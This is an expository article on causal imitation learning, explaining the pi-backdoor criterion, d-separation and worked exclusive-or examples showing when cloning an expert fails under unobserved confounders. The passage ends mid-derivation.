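# Graphical criteria for when imitation can succeed despite unobserved confounders

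## Imitation from recorded behaviour, causal diagrams and the meaning of imitability

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, the imitator, learns to act from records of an agent who already acts well, the expert, instead of by trial and error. It suits tasks for which nobody can write down a precise measure of success or in which experiments would be dangerous, and driving is the usual example of both. In behavioural cloning, the simplest form, the imitator learns to predict the expert's action from the recorded circumstances and uses that prediction as its policy, or rule of action. The main alternative, inverse reinforcement learning, first infers a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour, then searches for a policy that does well by that reward. Both methods normally assume that the imitator has the same inputs as the expert.

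In practice, the expert often acts on information that the records lack. A driver hears a horn that no sensor logged, or a doctor notices how a patient walks into the room. An unrecorded factor that influences both the expert's action and the outcome is called an unobserved confounder, and it can make an imitator do badly even if it copies the recorded behaviour perfectly. Since 2020, Elias Bareinboim, a computer scientist at Columbia University, and his collaborators have developed a theory of when this can happen. The theory starts from a causal diagram, a drawing of which variables directly affect which. From the diagram one can determine whether some policy based on the recorded variables is guaranteed to match the expert and, if so, which of those variables it should use.

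### A cue that the camera misses

*Causal Imitation Learning With Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2020) uses the example of drones filming a highway from above. A developer wants to learn from the footage how a car should accelerate. The footage shows a driver's acceleration X, and the speeds and positions Z of the driver's car and the car in front. It does not show the tail light L of the car in front, which the driver also watches. It also does not show the reward Y, which measures how well the driving goes and depends on X, Z and L.

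To show what can go wrong, Zhang and colleagues shrink every variable to a bit, 0 or 1, and connect the bits by exclusive-or. The symbol is ⊕, and the result is 1 when the two inputs differ and 0 when they agree. Z and a background input U are independent fair coin flips. The other values follow from three functions:

L = Z ⊕ U

X = Z ⊕ not-L

Y = X ⊕ Z ⊕ L

If we substitute the driver's rule for X into the last line, Z and L each occur twice and cancel. This leaves Y = 1, so the expert earns the full reward every time.

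The imitator has only the joint probabilities of X and Z. Since Z ⊕ L equals U, the driver's action is not-U, which is independent of Z. In the footage, the driver therefore chooses X = 1 half the time whatever the value of Z, so P(x|z) is always 0.5. A clone that reproduces this probability chooses at random, independently of U, so its reward, X ⊕ U, averages 0.5.

| Z | U | L | Expert's X | Expert's Y | Y if the imitator picks 0 | Y if the imitator picks 1 |
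|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The four rows are equally likely, and the imitator sees only the first column, Z. For either value of Z, the right action is 1 in one row and 0 in the other. So every policy that takes Z as its input, not just cloning, earns 0.5 in this model.

The developer would not notice this from the footage either. If the same drone filmed the clone, the joint probabilities of X and Z would be the same as before, and neither more data nor a better predictor would change anything. The clone has lost the link between the action and the tail light, and in this model that link is all of the driver's skill. Zhang and colleagues conclude in the slides of their 2020 conference talk that naive cloning can give a suboptimal policy even when the expert is optimal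 and the cloning is perfect. A later monograph, *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) by Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, leaves out Z and keeps X = not-U and Y = X ⊕ U. The expert's average reward is again twice the clone's.

However, an imitator can sometimes succeed without observing every input the expert uses. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a driver who reacts to car horns, H, while the imitator has cameras but no microphone. Three fair bits F, B and S describe the traffic in front, behind and to the side. The horn follows H = F ⊕ B ⊕ S, the driver sets X = H, and the reward is 1 exactly when X equals F ⊕ B ⊕ S. An imitator with all three camera views can compute the right action and earn 1, like the driver. Without the side camera, every policy based on F and B has an expected reward of 0.5.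 The horn is missing from the records in both cases, so success depends on whether the remaining variables make up for it. Determining this in general requires a more exact language than the two examples provide.

### Structural causal models and their diagrams

That language is the structural causal model, which Judea Pearl developed for reasoning about causes. A model M has four parts: a set of background inputs U, a set of variables V inside the system, one function for each variable in V, and a probability distribution P(u) over the background inputs. Running the model means drawing the background inputs at random and evaluating the functions in order, causes before effects. The three equations and the coin flips in the tail-light example form such a model. Zhang and colleagues split V into observed variables O and latent ones. On the highway, X and Z are observed and L and Y are latent.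 The observational distribution, P(o), is the joint distribution of the observed variables while the expert acts. It is all the imitator can learn from the footage, even with an unlimited supply.

Handing control to the imitator means changing one function. The intervention do(π) deletes the function by which the expert chose X and puts the policy π in its place, leaving every other function and the distribution of the background inputs alone. The resulting probabilities are

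P(v | do(π)) = Σ_u P(u) · π(x | pa*) · Π P(v | pa_V, u_V),

where the product runs over all variables except X, pa_V stands for the variables that directly affect V, and pa* stands for the covariates, the recorded variables that the policy may use. In the tail-light model the expert's rule tied X to U through the light. The policy cuts this tie, and the reward falls.

Probabilities after an intervention can differ sharply from probabilities in the records. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a physician chooses between two treatments based on a patient's age U, which is scaled to be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and is unknown to the learner. The physician gives treatment 1 to patients with U below 0.8 and treatment 0 to the rest. Patients on treatment 0 recover if U is below 0.4, and patients on treatment 1 recover only if U is below 0.4 − Δ, where 0 < Δ < 0.4. When Δ =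 0.2, a quarter of the recorded patients on treatment 1 recover, but none of those on treatment 0 do, because they all have U of at least 0.8. Yet giving everyone treatment 0 would cure 40 per cent of patients, while giving everyone treatment 1 would cure only 20 per cent.

An imitator rarely knows the functions, but it may know which variables affect which, and a causal diagram records just that. The diagram has a node for each variable in V and an arrow from A to B if A is an input to the function for B. A two-headed arrow between A and B represents an unobserved confounder, meaning a shared or correlated background input. If a hidden variable has a name, as the tail light does, the papers often draw it as a dashed node with ordinary arrows from it. In the highway example, arrows run from Z to L, from Z and L to X, and from Z, L and X to Y. One could equally replace L with a two-headed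 arrow between X and Y.

This is much weaker knowledge than it may seem. An arrow from A to B only allows the function for B to use A, and the function may ignore it. The substantive assumptions are the missing arrows, each of which rules out an influence. The diagram doesn't specify the strength or direction of an effect. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that if the recovery rule in the physician's clinic had 0.4 + Δ in place of 0.4 − Δ, the diagram would be identical but the other treatment would be better.

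The last ingredient is the policy space Π, the set of policies open to the imitator. The covariates available at each action determine this set. They must be recorded, and they cannot be effects of the action, since these do not exist yet when the imitator chooses. In the highway example, Π contains every rule π(x|z), including the rules that ignore Z. If the footage had shown the tail light and the imitator's car had a sensor for it, Π would also contain the driver's own rule and the difficulty would disappear. When there are several decisions, a policy is a list of rules, one per action, each with its own covariates. In an example about treating alcohol dependence, Bareinboim and colleagues compare a policy space in which the second treatment may depend on the patient's whole history with a subset of that space in which it may depend only on the response to the first treatment.

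### Chains, forks and colliders

Whether the recorded variables make up for a hidden one depends on how information can pass along the paths in a diagram. A path is a series of connected arrows between two variables, each pointing either way, that visits no variable twice. *d-Separation Without Tears* (2000), a tutorial on a University of California, Los Angeles blog, describes d-separation as a criterion for deciding from a causal graph whether one set of variables is independent of another, given a third. "Given" here means among cases in which the third set has fixed, known values. Whether two sets are independent in this sense depends on how the arrows meet at the variables in the middle of each path.

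In a chain, all the arrows point in the same direction. A scene in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) by de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine provides an example, in which a pedestrian makes a driver brake and braking switches on a dashboard light (pedestrian → brake → light). The light gives information about the pedestrian only through the brake. When the driver is known to be braking, the light gives no further information, because it is on whether or not a pedestrian is there. Conditioning on the middle variable, here the brake, therefore blocks the chain.

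In a fork, the middle variable is a common cause of the other two. *Causal Transfer for Imitation Learning and Decision Making under Sensor-shift* (Etesami and Geiger, 2020), the source of the highway drone example, describes a car in the slow lane that signals and then pulls out, while the driver behind sees the signal and slows down. The path is slowing ← light → lane change, but the drone misses the indicator light. In the footage, the car ahead changes lane exactly when the driver behind slows. A learner who took this for cause and effect would conclude that the other car will stay in its lane as long as the learner does not brake, which can end in a crash. Conditioning on the common cause blocks a fork, so the association disappears among cases with the same state of the light, but this is possible only if the light was recorded.

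A collider, where two arrows point into the middle variable, instead blocks the path until one conditions on that variable. The tail-light model contains the collider Z → L ← U. Z and U are independent coin flips, so knowing one doesn't help in guessing the other. But L = Z ⊕ U, so once L is known, Z determines U. Conditioning on an effect of the collider can also open the path, because the effect carries information about the collider.

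In general, a set of variables blocks a path if it contains the middle variable of some chain or fork on the path, or if the path has a collider and the set contains neither that collider nor any of its descendants. A set that blocks every path between X and Y d-separates them. Bareinboim and colleagues restate Pearl's theorem that if a set d-separates X and Y, they are independent given that set in every distribution compatible with the diagram. If the set does not d-separate them, they are dependent given it in at least one such distribution.

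Colliders can make an imitator's policy worse when it uses more information. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a variant of the highway example in which the tail light L has no direct effect on the reward, but the footage also shows the braking W of a car on the left. That car's driver responds to the same tail light, and unrecorded weather affects both W and the reward, so the path X ← L → W ↔ Y has a collider at W. An imitator that used only Z matched the expert's reward distribution almost exactly, with a total difference of 0.0018 over the possible rewards. One that cloned the driver from both Z and W differed by 0.2937. The size of this gap means little for real traffic, because the simulation was built around a known diagram. But the result shows that using every recorded variable to clone behaviour has no general justification.

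### What imitability requires

With these pieces Zhang and colleagues define the central notion. Take a causal diagram G and a policy space Π. The expert's reward distribution P(y) is imitable with respect to G and Π if there is a policy π in Π, uniquely computable from the observational distribution P(o), such that

P(y | do(π); M) = P(y; M) for every model M compatible with G.

The distribution of the reward while the expert acts is on the right, and the distribution after the imitator takes over is on the left.

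The reward is imitable in the diagram X → W → Y, where the action affects one recorded variable, which affects the reward, and there is no confounding. The imitator can ignore everything it observes and choose each action as often as the expert did, π(x) = P(x). Then P(y|do(π)) is the sum of P(y|w) P(w|x) P(x) over all x and w, which equals P(y). This result doesn't depend on particular functions, so it holds in all compatible models. A single compatible model in which no policy in Π matches the expert is enough to rule out imitability, and the exclusive-or model does so for the tail-light diagram.

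The policy may depend on the recorded distribution P(o), so different footage will usually yield different policies. But models that share a diagram and an observational distribution must also share an imitating policy, as Kumor and colleagues put it in their restatement, since the imitator cannot tell them apart. In the highway example, a second model can keep the coin flips and the functions for L and X but change the reward to Y = X ⊕ Z. The diagram still fits, because an arrow from L to Y permits an influence without requiring one, and the footage has the same distribution. In this second model, the expert and the clone both earn 0.5 on average. Imitability requires success in every model because whether cloning succeeds depends on a fact about the reward that the imitator cannot learn from any amount of footage.

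A finding that the expert is not imitable means that the diagram alone cannot rule out failure, although the actual probabilities in the records sometimes settle the question. It does not predict that a clone will fail on an actual road, or fail by much. One may fairly object that this standard is too strict, since exclusive-or rewards, in which a single wrong bit ruins the outcome, are constructed to prove a point, and a real tail light probably matters much less. The guarantee will be missing in some cases where imitation would have worked, but it is worth having where a bad policy causes accidents.

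The problem is set up without a known reward because it is often unclear what an expert is trying to achieve, perhaps even to the expert, and writing down a reward for every traffic situation is impractical. Without a reward, the developer cannot evaluate policies and choose the best. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with a driver whose action X sets the distance Y to the car in front, Y = X, where the reward is α times Y and α is unknown. A policy that picks X = 1 with probability q has an expected reward of αq. If α is positive the best q is 1, and if it is negative the best q is 0, but the footage of X and Y is identical in both cases. More generally, the effect of a policy on an unrecorded reward is never identifiable, meaning that the diagram and the records do not determine it. Imitation instead tries to match the expert's reward without determining its amount, assuming that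 the expert's performance was satisfactory.

It also explains why the definition requires matching the whole distribution of Y rather than only its average. If Y is a reward of 0 or 1, matching the average also matches the distribution. But Y may instead be something like a distance, which an unknown function converts into a score. A driver who always keeps 30 metres and one who keeps 5 metres half the time and 55 the other half have the same average distance, but any score that penalises tailgating will differ between them. If the distributions match, the expected scores match for every such function. Kumor and colleagues think of the reward as an adversary that looks for any difference between expert and imitator, so the imitator is safe if the two match in everything that affects the reward.

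Matching an expert is a more modest aim than acting optimally. In the example with the unknown α, suppose the driver picks X = 1 nine times out of ten because of occasional slips. A clone slips equally often, so both earn 0.9α, while anyone who knew that α is positive would always pick 1 and earn α. The physician's clinic is a more extreme case. With Δ = 0.2 the physician cures 20 per cent of patients, half of what treatment 0 for everyone would achieve. A clone that ignores age and gives treatment 1 to a random 80 per cent of patients cures 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 24 per cent. It cures more patients than the physician but fails to imitate the physician in the sense of the definition. Bareinboim and colleagues accordingly call a policy imitating if its expected reward is at least the expert's, a looser condition than equality. However, an imitator without access to the reward cannot tell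 whether it has done better or worse than the expert, and for behavioural cloning their theorems still establish exact equality.

### Where the question came from

The graphical theory predates its application to imitation. *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (2012) traces the backdoor and front-door criteria to papers Pearl published in 1993 and 1995. *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) proposed using diagrams to determine whether one's assumptions suffice to compute a causal effect from nonexperimental data, and to derive the formula if they do. The test for imitating a single decision adapts the backdoor criterion to a case in which the outcome is missing from the data.

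In machine learning, the subject arose from driving systems that had learned the wrong cue. De Haan and colleagues compared two hypothetical clones, one with the dashboard in view and one without. The first learns to brake when the dashboard's brake light is on. It predicts the recorded driver very well but drives badly, because the light comes on only after somebody has braked. They also cited earlier results from a realistic driving simulator, where a clone that received the car's past positions predicted held-out expert data better than one that did not, but averaged 6.49 collisions compared with the other's 3.38. The phenomenon became known as causal confusion. Unlike in the tail-light problem, the expert and imitator have the same observations, but the imitator relies on the wrong ones. The remedy is also different, because de Haan and colleagues let the imitator query the expert or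 try out policies in the environment, neither of which is possible with a fixed set of records.

Etesami and Geiger studied imitation when the demonstrator, the observer who records the behaviour, and the agent in training have different sensors, a mismatch they called sensor-shift. Their method requires a record of the action's outcome and knowledge of how the observer's and the trained agent's sensors relate to the true state of the world. Later in 2020, Zhang and colleagues replaced both requirements with a causal diagram and gave a complete test for a single decision. Kumor and colleagues extended the test to sequences of decisions in work first released in 2021.

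*Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) lists temporally correlated noise among the recognised causal problems of imitation, alongside causal confusion, sensor-shift and unobserved confounders. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) distinguishes confounders that the expert perceives, such as the tail light, from those that influence the records but that neither the expert nor the imitator perceives. Causal diagrams represent both kinds with the same two-headed arrow.

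## The backdoor test for a single decision

An expert's action and reward can be associated because the action affects the reward or because another factor affects both. When an imitator takes over, only the rule for choosing the action changes, so the action's effect on the reward stays the same. An association that comes from a common cause disappears unless the imitator's covariates capture it. In the tail-light example they did not, and the clone lost half the reward. For a single action, Zhang and colleagues turned this observation into a test on the causal diagram.

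### The criterion

Let Pa(Π) be the set of covariates available to the imitator, and let G′ be the diagram G without the arrows that leave X. A set of variables Z satisfies the π-backdoor criterion if

Z ⊆ Pa(Π), and Z d-separates X from Y in G′.

Such a set is called π-backdoor admissible. Deleting the arrows that leave X removes every path along which the action affects the reward. Each remaining path between X and Y starts with an arrow into X and is called a backdoor path. An admissible set must block all of them.

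In the tail-light diagram, one backdoor path is X ← L → Y. Its only middle variable is the tail light, which the drone did not record, so no admissible set exists. Suppose instead that the light influences the driver but doesn't directly affect the reward, so the diagram has no arrow from L to Y. The backdoor paths are then X ← Z → Y and X ← L ← Z → Y. Z blocks both, so the imitator can match this driver without seeing the light. In the horn example, the backdoor paths run from X back through the horn to the traffic in front, behind and to the side, and from there to the reward. The three camera views block them all. Without the side camera, the path X ← H ← S → Y stays open.

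Pearl's original backdoor criterion is used to estimate the effect of X on Y from data that contain both. The analyst needs Z only in the data, but an imitator also has to observe Z when it acts, because its policy takes Z as input. A variable that appears in the footage but that the car's own sensors cannot detect therefore does not help. Unlike the analyst, the imitator does not need the reward to be in the data.

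The test's name has varied. Zhang and colleagues called it the imitation backdoor criterion in a June 2020 technical report, and Bareinboim and colleagues use nearly the same name for the version that covers several actions.

### Why cloning on an admissible set works

If Z is admissible, the policy π(x|z) = P(x|z) reproduces the expert's reward distribution. The proof by Zhang and colleagues takes only a few lines. While the expert acts, the ordinary laws of probability give

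P(y) = Σ_{x,z} P(z) · P(x|z) · P(y|x,z).

The last factor is the distribution of the reward in those cases where the expert chose x. It may reflect the expert's hidden reasons for choosing x as well as the effect of x itself. To separate the two, the proof uses the do-calculus, a set of three rules by Pearl for relating probabilities under intervention to probabilities without it. Rule 2 states that if Z d-separates X from Y in G′, then

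P(y|x,z) = P(y|do(x),z).

In other words, among cases with the same z, seeing the expert choose x is exactly as informative about the reward as forcing the action to be x. With this substitution, the expert's reward distribution becomes

P(y) = Σ_{x,z} P(z) · P(x|z) · P(y|do(x),z).

Now let the imitator act. The covariates are not effects of the action, so their distribution is still P(z). The policy picks x from z and fresh randomness alone, so for a given z and x the reward follows P(y|do(x),z). This gives

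P(y|do(π)) = Σ_{x,z} P(z) · π(x|z) · P(y|do(x),z).

The two sums differ only in the middle factor, and setting π(x|z) = P(x|z) makes them equal.

The imitator cannot compute P(y|do(x),z), because the records do not contain the reward. But this factor appears in both sums, so the test can work without its value. The imitator only has to estimate P(x|z), which involves recorded variables alone.

Informally, once Z is known, the expert's other reasons for choosing an action are related to the reward only through the action. The imitator can therefore replace those reasons with random draws, but it must copy the expert's probabilities and not just the most common action. If a driver in situation z brakes six times out of ten, the imitator should brake at random six times out of ten. An imitator that always brakes there may earn more or less reward than the driver, and we could not tell which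 from the records. Zhang and colleagues raise this concern about standard supervised learning, which outputs a single predicted action when matching the expert may require the full distribution.

Kumor and colleagues describe the criterion as a method for choosing covariates. Once the covariates are chosen, density estimation can fit a random policy and supervised learning a deterministic one. The equality above is exact only if the estimate of P(x|z) is exact, so with finite data the match is approximate. For a single decision, these errors do not build up, because the imitator meets each situation z as often as the expert did and so never drifts into situations that the records do not cover.

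Zhang and colleagues also proved the converse, that no policy carries the guarantee if there is no admissible set.

### When the imitator sees what the expert saw

Ordinary behavioural cloning is a special case. According to the direct-parents theorem of Zhang and colleagues, the expert's reward is imitable if the imitator has access to every direct cause, or parent, of X in the diagram and no two-headed arrow points into X. The imitating policy is P(x|pa(X)), where pa(X) denotes the parents of X.

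To prove this, it is enough to show that the parents form an admissible set. With two-headed arrows ruled out, every backdoor path starts with an arrow from a parent into X. Since this arrow points away from the parent, the parent cannot be a collider on the path, so conditioning on it blocks the path.

Both conditions are necessary for the argument. In the model from Bareinboim and colleagues where X = not-U and Y = X ⊕ U, the action has no parents in the diagram, so the imitator trivially has access to all of them. But U is an unobserved confounder of X and Y, and the clone earns half as much as the expert.

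*When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?* makes a similar distinction for reinforcement learning in general. The distinction depends on whether the learner could itself execute the policy that generated the data, because it observes everything that policy used. This is automatically true of a learner that explores on its own, but may not be true of one that only has records from somebody with different information.

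When records are incomplete, cloning from whichever of the expert's inputs they contain is a bad rule, although the theorem might suggest it. In the horn example, the driver reacts only to the horn, which is missing from the records, so the rule leaves the imitator with no covariates. The imitator then picks each action half the time and earns 0.5, whereas it would earn 1 by cloning from the three camera views, which the driver never used.

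### One check instead of a search

Applying the definition directly would mean trying every subset of the available covariates, and 30 covariates already have more than a billion subsets. Fortunately, a single candidate is enough. If any admissible set exists, then

Z* = An(Y) ∩ Pa(Π)

is also admissible. An(Y) stands for the ancestors of Y, the variables from which a chain of arrows leads to Y. Zhang and colleagues obtain this result in the course of proving that the criterion is necessary. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* states it as a separate lemma and uses the ancestors of X or Y. The two versions agree because X is assumed to affect Y, which makes every ancestor of X an ancestor of Y too. (If X did not affect Y, any policy would match the expert.)

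To see why one candidate suffices, suppose that Z* leaves a backdoor path open. Then every variable on the path is an ancestor of X or Y. This holds for colliders because, under d-separation, an open path requires each collider or one of its descendants to be in Z*, and Z* contains only ancestors of Y. It holds for any other variable because the arrows along the path lead from it to X, Y or a collider. Z* therefore contains every variable on the path that the imitator has access to. But Z* cannot contain the middle variable of any chain or fork on the path, because that would block the path. So the imitator has no access to these middle variables, and no other choice of covariates can block the path at them either.

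A different set could still block the path at a collider by leaving out the collider and all its descendants. But the collider is an ancestor of X or Y, so a chain of arrows leads from it to one of them. Every variable on this chain after the collider is one of its descendants and is therefore not in the set, so the chain is open and can replace the part of the path beyond the collider. The same reasoning applies to each collider on the path. Some open connection between X and Y therefore always remains, so if Z* fails, every other set fails too.

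A single d-separation check therefore determines imitability for one action, and fast algorithms exist for this check. In the horn example, Z* consists of the three camera views and passes the check. In the tail-light example, Z* is {Z} and fails, so there is no need to check the empty set separately.

### Why smaller sets are better

Although Z* is enough to decide whether imitation is possible, it may be a poor input for a policy, because it contains every available ancestor of the reward whether or not the imitator needs it. Imagine a driver who slows down after a radio warning that the records lack. The warning was a response to fog, and the fog also reduces visibility, which affects the reward. The backdoor path is

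X ← warning ← fog → visibility → Y.

If fog and visibility are both available, Z* contains both, but either one alone blocks the path. A policy based only on fog will generally differ from one based only on visibility, yet both reproduce the expert's reward distribution.

The smaller set makes P(x|z) easier to estimate. Ten binary covariates have 1,024 possible combinations of values, so 10,000 recorded decisions average fewer than ten per combination. With three covariates, there are eight combinations, and the average is 1,250. Models such as neural networks can reduce this problem by sharing information between combinations, but they do not remove it.

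*Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* recommends small admissible sets for this reason and points to polynomial-time algorithms that find the smallest one, or the one with the lowest total cost if each variable has a cost, such as the price of a sensor. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a simpler procedure, which starts from any admissible set and removes variables until no more can be removed. This also takes polynomial time, but another admissible set may be smaller than the result.

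Too many inputs can worsen performance even if all of them are harmless in principle. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) trained simulated walking robots to navigate mazes and varied how many past time steps the policy could use. Between one and ten steps worked best. With a hundred steps, the performance of methods that estimate the long-run value of actions collapsed, while behavioural cloning was less affected. They attribute the collapse to instability in such large input spaces.

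### When an extra variable does harm

A covariate that opens a backdoor path causes an error that, unlike estimation error, does not shrink with more footage. A small model of a highway shows how this happens.

Let L be 1 if the tail light of the car in front is on, and let U be 1 if the road is icy. L and U are independent fair bits. The driver brakes when the light is on, so X = L. A car on the left brakes if the light is on or the road is icy, so W = L or U. The reward Y is 0 only if the driver brakes on ice, so Y = not (X and U). The records contain X and W, but not L or U.

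| L | U | W | Expert's X | Expert's Y | Chance of Y = 1, clone without W | Chance of Y = 1, clone with W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| | | | **Average** | **0.75** | **0.75** | **0.67** |

The expert loses the reward in one of four equally likely cases and earns 0.75. A clone that ignores W brakes half the time, whether or not there is ice. It brakes on ice in a quarter of all cases, so it also earns 0.75.

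A clone that uses W learns from the footage that the expert never brakes when the car on the left does not, and brakes with probability P(X = 1|W = 1) = 2/3 when it does. The car on the left always brakes on ice, so this clone brakes on two thirds of icy roads, compared with half for the expert. It therefore brakes on ice in a third of all cases and earns only 2/3.

The clone with W matches the records better than the clone without it. It brakes half the time overall, like the expert, and it reproduces the joint distribution of X and W perfectly, which the clone without W does not. But its braking depends on the ice, U, through W, while the expert's braking is independent of U.

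In the diagram, the only backdoor path is

X ← L → W ← U → Y.

W is a collider, so the path is blocked unless the imitator conditions on W, and the empty set is admissible. Conditioning on W makes L and U dependent, because if the car on the left brakes and the tail light was off, the road must have been icy. The proof then fails at Rule 2. When W = 1 and the expert brakes, the road is icy half the time, so P(Y = 1|X = 1, W = 1) is 1/2. If someone forces the car to brake whenever W = 1, the road is icy in two cases out of three, so P(Y = 1|do(X = 1), W = 1) is 1/3.

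The single check described above gives the right answer here. No chain of arrows leads from W to Y, so W is not an ancestor of the reward and Z* is empty. If W did affect the reward directly, for example because the car on the left gets in the way when it brakes, Z* would be {W} and the check would fail. Conditioning on W would open the path through the ice, and not conditioning on it would leave X ← L → W → Y open, so no choice of covariates would work.

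Having W available does not cause the harm, because a policy space that includes W still contains every rule that ignores it. An additional covariate can therefore never make an imitable reward non-imitable. Using W can also make the clone earn more than the expert. If braking on ice were the only way to earn the reward (Y = X ∧ U), the expert and the clone without W would each earn 1/4, and the clone with W would earn 1/3.

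We cannot tell from the footage whether W belongs in the policy. In a variant of the example, L, U, W and the original reward are unchanged, but the driver watches the car on the left instead of the tail light. The driver never brakes when that car doesn't, and brakes at random two times out of three when it does. X and W have the same joint distribution as before, but the backdoor path is now X ← W ← U → Y. W is the middle of a chain on this path, so the policy has to include it.

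| | Driver watches the tail light | Driver watches the car on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Clone without W | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Clone with W | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Each clone earns the same reward in both columns because it follows the same rule on the same roads. The expert's reward differs between the columns, so a different clone matches it in each. To choose between the two clones, the developer must know what the driver was looking at, and the diagram represents that knowledge.

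### The 2020 highway experiment

The same kind of collider caused the failure in Zhang and colleagues' highway experiment, where unrecorded weather replaces the ice. Z is the speed of the car in front, and X is the speed of the driver's own car. The policy has to include Z because it influences both the driver and the reward. {Z} is admissible, but the collider at W makes {Z, W} inadmissible.

The distance from the expert's reward distribution is 0.0018 for {Z} and 0.2937 for {Z, W}. Each distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over the two possible rewards, so the larger one corresponds to a gap of about 0.15 in the average reward.

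Only the two cars' speeds came from real traffic, recorded by drones over German highways. Zhang and colleagues constructed everything else to make the harm large. They first ran an automated search over models with binary variables for one in which a clone does well without W and badly with it. In the resulting model, L and U each equal 1 with probability about 0.62, W = L ∧ U, X = L, and Y = X ⊕ U. Cloning without W scores 0.472, the same as the expert, while cloning with W scores 0.292. They then applied these mechanisms to the speed data, defining the tail light by whether the difference between the two cars' speeds exceeded a threshold.

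The result held across repeated runs and two methods of learning. In 100 runs with small neural networks trained by supervised learning, the reward varied widely, but policies given W clearly earned less. Another 100 runs with generative networks, which learn a whole distribution of actions, gave the same ranking. The generative policies with and without W both reproduced the distribution of the driver's speeds well, so a developer who compared only the speeds would have missed the problem.

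Bareinboim and colleagues drew 10,000 random models for each of several diagrams with two actions. Unlike a search for a bad case, this gives some idea of how common bad cases are. In a diagram where one of the recorded covariates biases the policy, the reward from cloning on all covariates differed from the expert's average reward by 0.13 per cent on average. With an admissible set, the difference was 0.04 per cent, which is sampling error. The typical harm is therefore slight when the mechanisms are random. Real mechanisms are not random draws, though, and it seems unwise to rely on this average where a single bad policy could cause accidents.

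The maze experiments of Tagor and colleagues show a much larger effect, but for a partly different reason. In one, a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", has a compass W. The compass reading depends on the robot's true orientation O, which only the expert observes, and on a hidden wind U, which also affects how hard the goal is to reach. Using the compass opens the path Y ← U → W ← O → X. In the medium-sized maze, the expert reached the goal in 87.6 per cent of attempts. Behavioural cloning without the compass succeeded in 77.9 per cent, and cloning from all covariates never succeeded.

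That gap, unlike the one in the braking example, appeared only after the wind had changed. For the three other learning methods that Tagor and colleagues tracked during training, the versions with the compass did about as well as those without it, and sometimes better, while the wind was the same as in the demonstrations. A test in the original wind would therefore have given a developer no reason to remove the compass. The π-backdoor criterion does not cover a changed environment, because imitability is defined by comparing expert and imitator under the same background conditions. The exact guarantee also does not apply here because the robot's orientation is hidden, so leaving out the compass only made a good approximation possible.

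## Why failing the test rules out any guarantee

To prove that imitation is not guaranteed to succeed without a π-backdoor admissible set, Zhang and colleagues build a model that fits the diagram but in which every available policy fails. The model is artificial, so the proof's correctness does not determine how much a developer should worry.

### Refuting imitability with one model or two

One compatible model in which no available policy matches the expert is enough to refute imitability, as the exclusive-or model of the tail light showed.

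Two models can also do it together if they have the same diagram and the same observational distribution but no imitating policy in common.

A guarantee can be impossible even if each model is easy to imitate on its own. Suppose a driver sees a fair bit U, which is hidden from the imitator, and sets X = U. The imitator has no covariates. In one model, the reward is 1 only when X and U are both 1. In the other, it is 1 only when both are 0. Each driver earns the reward half the time. To match the first driver, the imitator must always pick 1, and to match the second it must always pick 0. But the records are the same in both models, with X = 1 half the time, so the imitator can't tell which model it is in. A clone that copies the recorded frequencies picks at random and earns 1/4 on average in either model.

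The two-model argument is older than the theory of imitability. Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions*, call it the conventional technique for proving that a causal effect is not identifiable. The proof uses two models that share a diagram and records but differ in the effect. It needs two because an effect has only one value in any one model. Imitability compares the expert's reward with the imitator's within the same model, so one model can be enough to refute it.

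### The smallest case with a covariate

Without covariates, one hidden bit U is enough for a counterexample, such as X = U and Y = X ⊕ U. A covariate makes a counterexample harder to construct because the imitator may be able to infer something about U from it.

The icy highway provides an example if the car on the left also affects the reward directly. Call that car's braking Z. With two-headed arrows in place of the unrecorded tail light and ice, the diagram is

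X ↔ Z ↔ Y, together with X → Y and Z → Y.

As before, the test fails whether or not the policy uses Z.

For the counterexample, let U1 and U2 be independent fair bits, and let

X = U1

Z = U1 ⊕ U2

Y = X ⊕ Z ⊕ U2.

| Z | U1 | U2 | Expert's X | Expert's Y | Y if the imitator picks 0 | Y if the imitator picks 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
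| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

While the expert acts, each hidden bit enters Y twice and cancels. U1 enters through X and through Z, and U2 enters through Z and directly. The expert therefore always gets Y = 0. (If 1 is the desirable value, putting a "not" in front of the last formula gives the expert a constant reward of 1.)

The imitator can tell from the covariate Z whether the two hidden bits differ, but not what either bit is. Each value of Z has two equally likely rows that require opposite actions. Every policy, including a randomized one, therefore gets Y = 0 exactly half the time.

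### The parity construction

Zhang and colleagues extend this model to any number of covariates. They begin with diagrams in which the policy may use every variable except X and Y. Suppose that the test fails, so the candidate set Z*, which contains all available ancestors of the reward, leaves a backdoor path open. Z* would block the path at any chain or fork, so every variable between X and Y on the path must be a collider. Since arrows point into a collider from both sides, the links between colliders are two-headed. The links at the ends are two-headed too: a backdoor path starts with an arrow into X, and an arrow from Y to the last collider would create a loop, because that collider is an ancestor of Y. The path therefore has the form

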